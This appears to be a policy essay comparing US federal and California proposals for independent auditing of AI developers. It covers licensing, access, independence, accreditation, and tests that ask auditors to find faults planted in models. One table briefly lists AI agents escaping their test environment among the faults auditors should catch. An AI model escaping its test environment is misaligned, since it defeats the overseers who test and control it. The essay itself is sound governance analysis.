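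The rules on access and reporting are better than most arrangements evaluators have negotiated for themselves. A developer would have to provide the records, staff and systems an IVO reasonably needed. The developer could impose security rules, but the IVO would have to describe any important limit on its access. The IVO would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, with reasons for the redactions. Federal and participating state officials could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction they thought too broad.

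### California's laws and the White House accord

California enacted two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to develop criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors by January 2029 and then bans unregistered people from selling or conducting the audits it covers, according to the official digest on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate auditors and remove them from the register.

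Neither law requires a developer to admit an auditor. SB 813 explicitly leaves audits voluntary. It lets an IVO take money from the company it assesses if the payment doesn't depend on the result. AB 1405 forbids an auditor to seek or negotiate a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version would have banned auditors from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. That would have been a much better safeguard, because an auditor can please a future employer without discussing a job until the audit is over.

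Governor Gavin Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend in November whether to require embedded evaluators and set standards for an adequate audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. The FRONTIER Act could block such plans. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning third-party audits of catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

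The White House accord of 29 September is a one-page voluntary pledge by six companies. Each company commits to working with an outside auditor or evaluator, who will assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company decides for itself what those measures are intended to do. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the document has no penalties, names no auditors and sets no technical standards for what they must test.

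On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the hiring deadline just by signing a contract. The companies also have until 31 January to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place, so they may choose their auditors a month before they settle the standards they will be audited against.

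| | California's two laws | White House accord | FRONTIER Act, for licensed IVOs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In law, but audits stay voluntary | Voluntary pledge | Bill |
| Competence | State criteria due by 2028 | Not defined | Licence based on a written plan and staff qualifications |
| Access | SB 813 gives auditors no right to it | Not defined | Everything reasonably necessary |
| Independence | Pay cannot depend on the result; limits on conflicts of interest | "Independent", without a definition | Independence from the AI industry, with details left to regulations |
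| Publication | IVOs report their methods and funding changes to the state | Auditors report to a board committee | Summary and redacted report within 30 days |

Anthropic circulated a weaker draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web, the bill would not have required evaluators to hold a licence. Evaluators would not have had to satisfy a hostile official, but the government would also have had no power to revoke a licence.

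### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

Companies can already get their management of AI certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. The standard covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which it controls its development or use of AI. The organisation must, among other things, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, audit itself and have managers review the results. An outside certifier examines documents and records and interviews staff to check that the management system meets the standard and that people follow it.

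This is useful information, because a company is unlikely to fix a fault that is nobody's responsibility. But the certificate does not show that any particular model is safe, accurate or fair, and the standard sets no minimum score for models. Suppose a hiring software company writes a procedure for testing its models for bias once a year. It decides for itself how large a gap between groups is acceptable, runs the tests on time and keeps perfect records. A certifier could find all of this in order even if a programming error had made every test meaningless. The certificate also covers only the activities in its stated scope, so customers need to check that the scope includes the product they're buying.

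Some newer schemes add testing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes one from the accountants' association AICPA and the certification company AIUC that combines an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. The tests address the main weakness of a management certificate, as long as they are hard enough to reveal problems.

### Accreditation and its sellers

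An accreditation body checks whether a certifier or auditor is competent and impartial. Desai wants more such checks in AI. She argues that the White House accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor or what independence requires, so two companies could fulfil the same commitment with audits of very different rigour. She also warns about firms that assess controls they helped to design. She recommends minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of auditors' work, with accreditation where appropriate.

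Her company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses. Rules that favoured accredited firms would bring it customers and exclude some of its rivals. BABL AI, which sells audits of hiring software, supported California's register of auditors, and its founder testified for the bill. Registered auditors will have to show their registration number in their advertising, which may well impress customers who don't know how little registration proves.

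Desai may still be right about the accord, but the commercial interest is a reason to ask what accreditation would measure. An accreditation body can easily check that a firm employs qualified people, keeps good files and declares its conflicts of interest, but checking that the firm finds faults is harder. A scheme based on record-keeping would suit established assurance firms and might exclude small research groups that are better at testing models.

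### The people an audit team needs

*Expected AI expertise for external assessors*, from a certifier's handbook, calls for knowledge of AI technology, cybersecurity, risk management and regulation. The assessment team must cover all of these areas together, even if no single assessor does. According to Jefferson Public Radio, guidelines by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, also call for experts in privacy, mental health, bias and physical safety, and for auditors to examine the incentives inside AI companies.

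Faults from the earlier cases show why one kind of expert isn't enough.

| Fault | Specialist likely to notice it |
|---|---|
| Hiring games that don't predict who will do the job well | Workplace psychologist |
| A disparity hidden by pooling data from different jobs | Statistician |
| DNA test samples that are easier than real casework | Forensic analyst |
| A low score caused by poor prompting | Specialist in elicitation |
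| AI agents that escape their test environment | Security engineer |
| A procedure that lets staff skip a safety test | Auditor of internal controls |

Maurice Chiodo's rule that an audit team should match the development team role for role is a good way to notice missing skills. But an audit team that only matched the development team would also copy its gaps. If a company that makes hiring software employed no workplace psychologist, its auditors wouldn't either, and nobody would ask whether the product worked. The rule is best used as a minimum, to which the auditors add experts in the harm the product could do.

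Most auditors of leading AI companies cannot meet even that minimum. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. The FRONTIER Act appears designed for a shortage of auditors, because the duty to retain an IVO would begin only a year after the government has licensed one that can take on a client. An IVO could hire subcontractors for specialised work, and a federal watchdog would report every year on whether there were enough IVOs.

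The shortage of qualified auditors also makes independence harder. The people who best understand leading AI models have often worked for the companies that build them, or hope to. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, notes that developers also use outside assessors to add expertise or capacity to their own testing. This work is legitimate but closer to contracting than to auditing, and a group that helped run a developer's tests would be a poor choice to judge them later. An independence rule could disqualify most of the competent candidates if it is very strict, or make independence meaningless if it is lax.

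#### How to test an auditor

The FRONTIER Act would require applicants for an IVO licence to submit their proposed methods and their staff's technical qualifications. The Under Secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate. This process would mostly assess documents, although regulations could add a practical test.

A practical test could work like the auditing games that researchers have run at Anthropic and elsewhere. The regulator would give each applicant some models with planted faults and some without, and count how many the applicant classified correctly. If the test included ten faulty models and applicants had to identify at least eight, an auditor with a 90% chance of identifying each one would pass about 93% of the time, while an auditor with a 50% chance would pass about 5% of the time. Including sound models would let the regulator identify applicants who called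 every model faulty.

Applicants would learn what kinds of fault to expect, so the regulator would have to keep inventing new ones. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Even so, the result would be better evidence of an auditor's skill than a list of degrees.

A licensing law could require such a trial. Buyers seldom have the means to run one, but they can ask an auditor how many clients have failed its audits and what serious faults its methods would miss. An auditor who can't name any such fault probably doesn't understand its own methods.

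### Who chooses and who pays

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator who introduced AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had admitted holding back: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Banning fees that depend on an audit's result doesn't solve this, because an auditor that gives a failing result may still lose next year's contract.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, suggests that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators. Anthropic has endorsed the idea. A pool would end direct payment from developer to auditor, but it would achieve little if the developer still chose the auditor, because lenient auditors would still get most of the work. Even the unpaid investigators of the Hugging Face attack worried about their relationship with OpenAI. The body that runs the pool would therefore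 also have to assign the auditors, and the law would have to require developers to admit them.

Random assignment is the simplest way to prevent shopping. Scholl objects that every licensed IVO would then get the same share of the work, which would destroy the competition meant to make IVOs improve their tests. This is true of a simple lottery, but a regulator could make IVOs compete to find faults by giving more assignments to those that did well in practical trials and whose findings were confirmed when another IVO repeated the work. The scheme would require a regulator that could tell good audits from bad ones and resist pressure from developers, so it would move much of the problem from the auditors to the government.

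More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed an open letter in September calling for standards for independent evaluators. They want companies to use evaluators who have full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also suggest that companies give several groups the same access that company safety staff have.

Using several auditors can make a pass much more or much less reliable, depending on who publishes the results. Suppose two independent auditors each catch 90% of faulty systems. If the developer can advertise a pass from either one, a faulty system has a 19% chance of getting through, compared with 1% if both must pass it. Requiring both passes would also fail more sound systems. If each auditor wrongly failed 5% of them, about 10% would fail at least one audit, and someone would have to settle the disagreements.

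Someone also has to check the auditors after they start work. Siegel-Singh thinks evaluators should share their results so that others can judge the quality of their work. This costs little and would help with technical tests, but much of the evidence about leading AI models is confidential. To check audits that rely on it, a regulator would need the power to look at the auditor's files and repeat some of the work, as the FRONTIER Act would allow.

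### Legal duties and minimal compliance

Bauer-Kahan worries that companies will test their models to reassure the public without really looking for problems. She thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned on Jefferson Public Radio that organisations that do an assessment only because the law requires it are more likely to do the minimum, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes.

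There is evidence for both views. Almost all the audits published under New York's hiring law cover only the categories the law requires, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites that law as one that seems too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. But HireVue, which had no legal duty to get an audit, exaggerated the scope of the one it commissioned.

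If the law demands a particular calculation, companies will supply it and usually nothing else. They are less able to narrow the audit if they must admit a competent auditor, answer the auditor's questions and publish the findings. The FRONTIER Act's rules for IVOs are mostly of the second kind. The Act's yearly compliance audit is easier to pass with minimal effort, because a developer could write an undemanding safety framework and follow it exactly. To limit this, the bill has the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

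California considered encouraging companies to do more than the law requires. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 813 covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as well as audits of legal compliance. The final law defines a covered audit as one that examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

O'Shaughnessy's point about support inside the company is harder to address with better drafting. OpenAI's researchers answered the Hugging Face investigators' questions in some depth when the company had volunteered. If it faced penalties of up to $1 million a day, its lawyers might want to approve every answer. Private interviews would help, and the FRONTIER Act would give an IVO access to a developer's staff, but it doesn't specify whether the company's lawyers could sit in.
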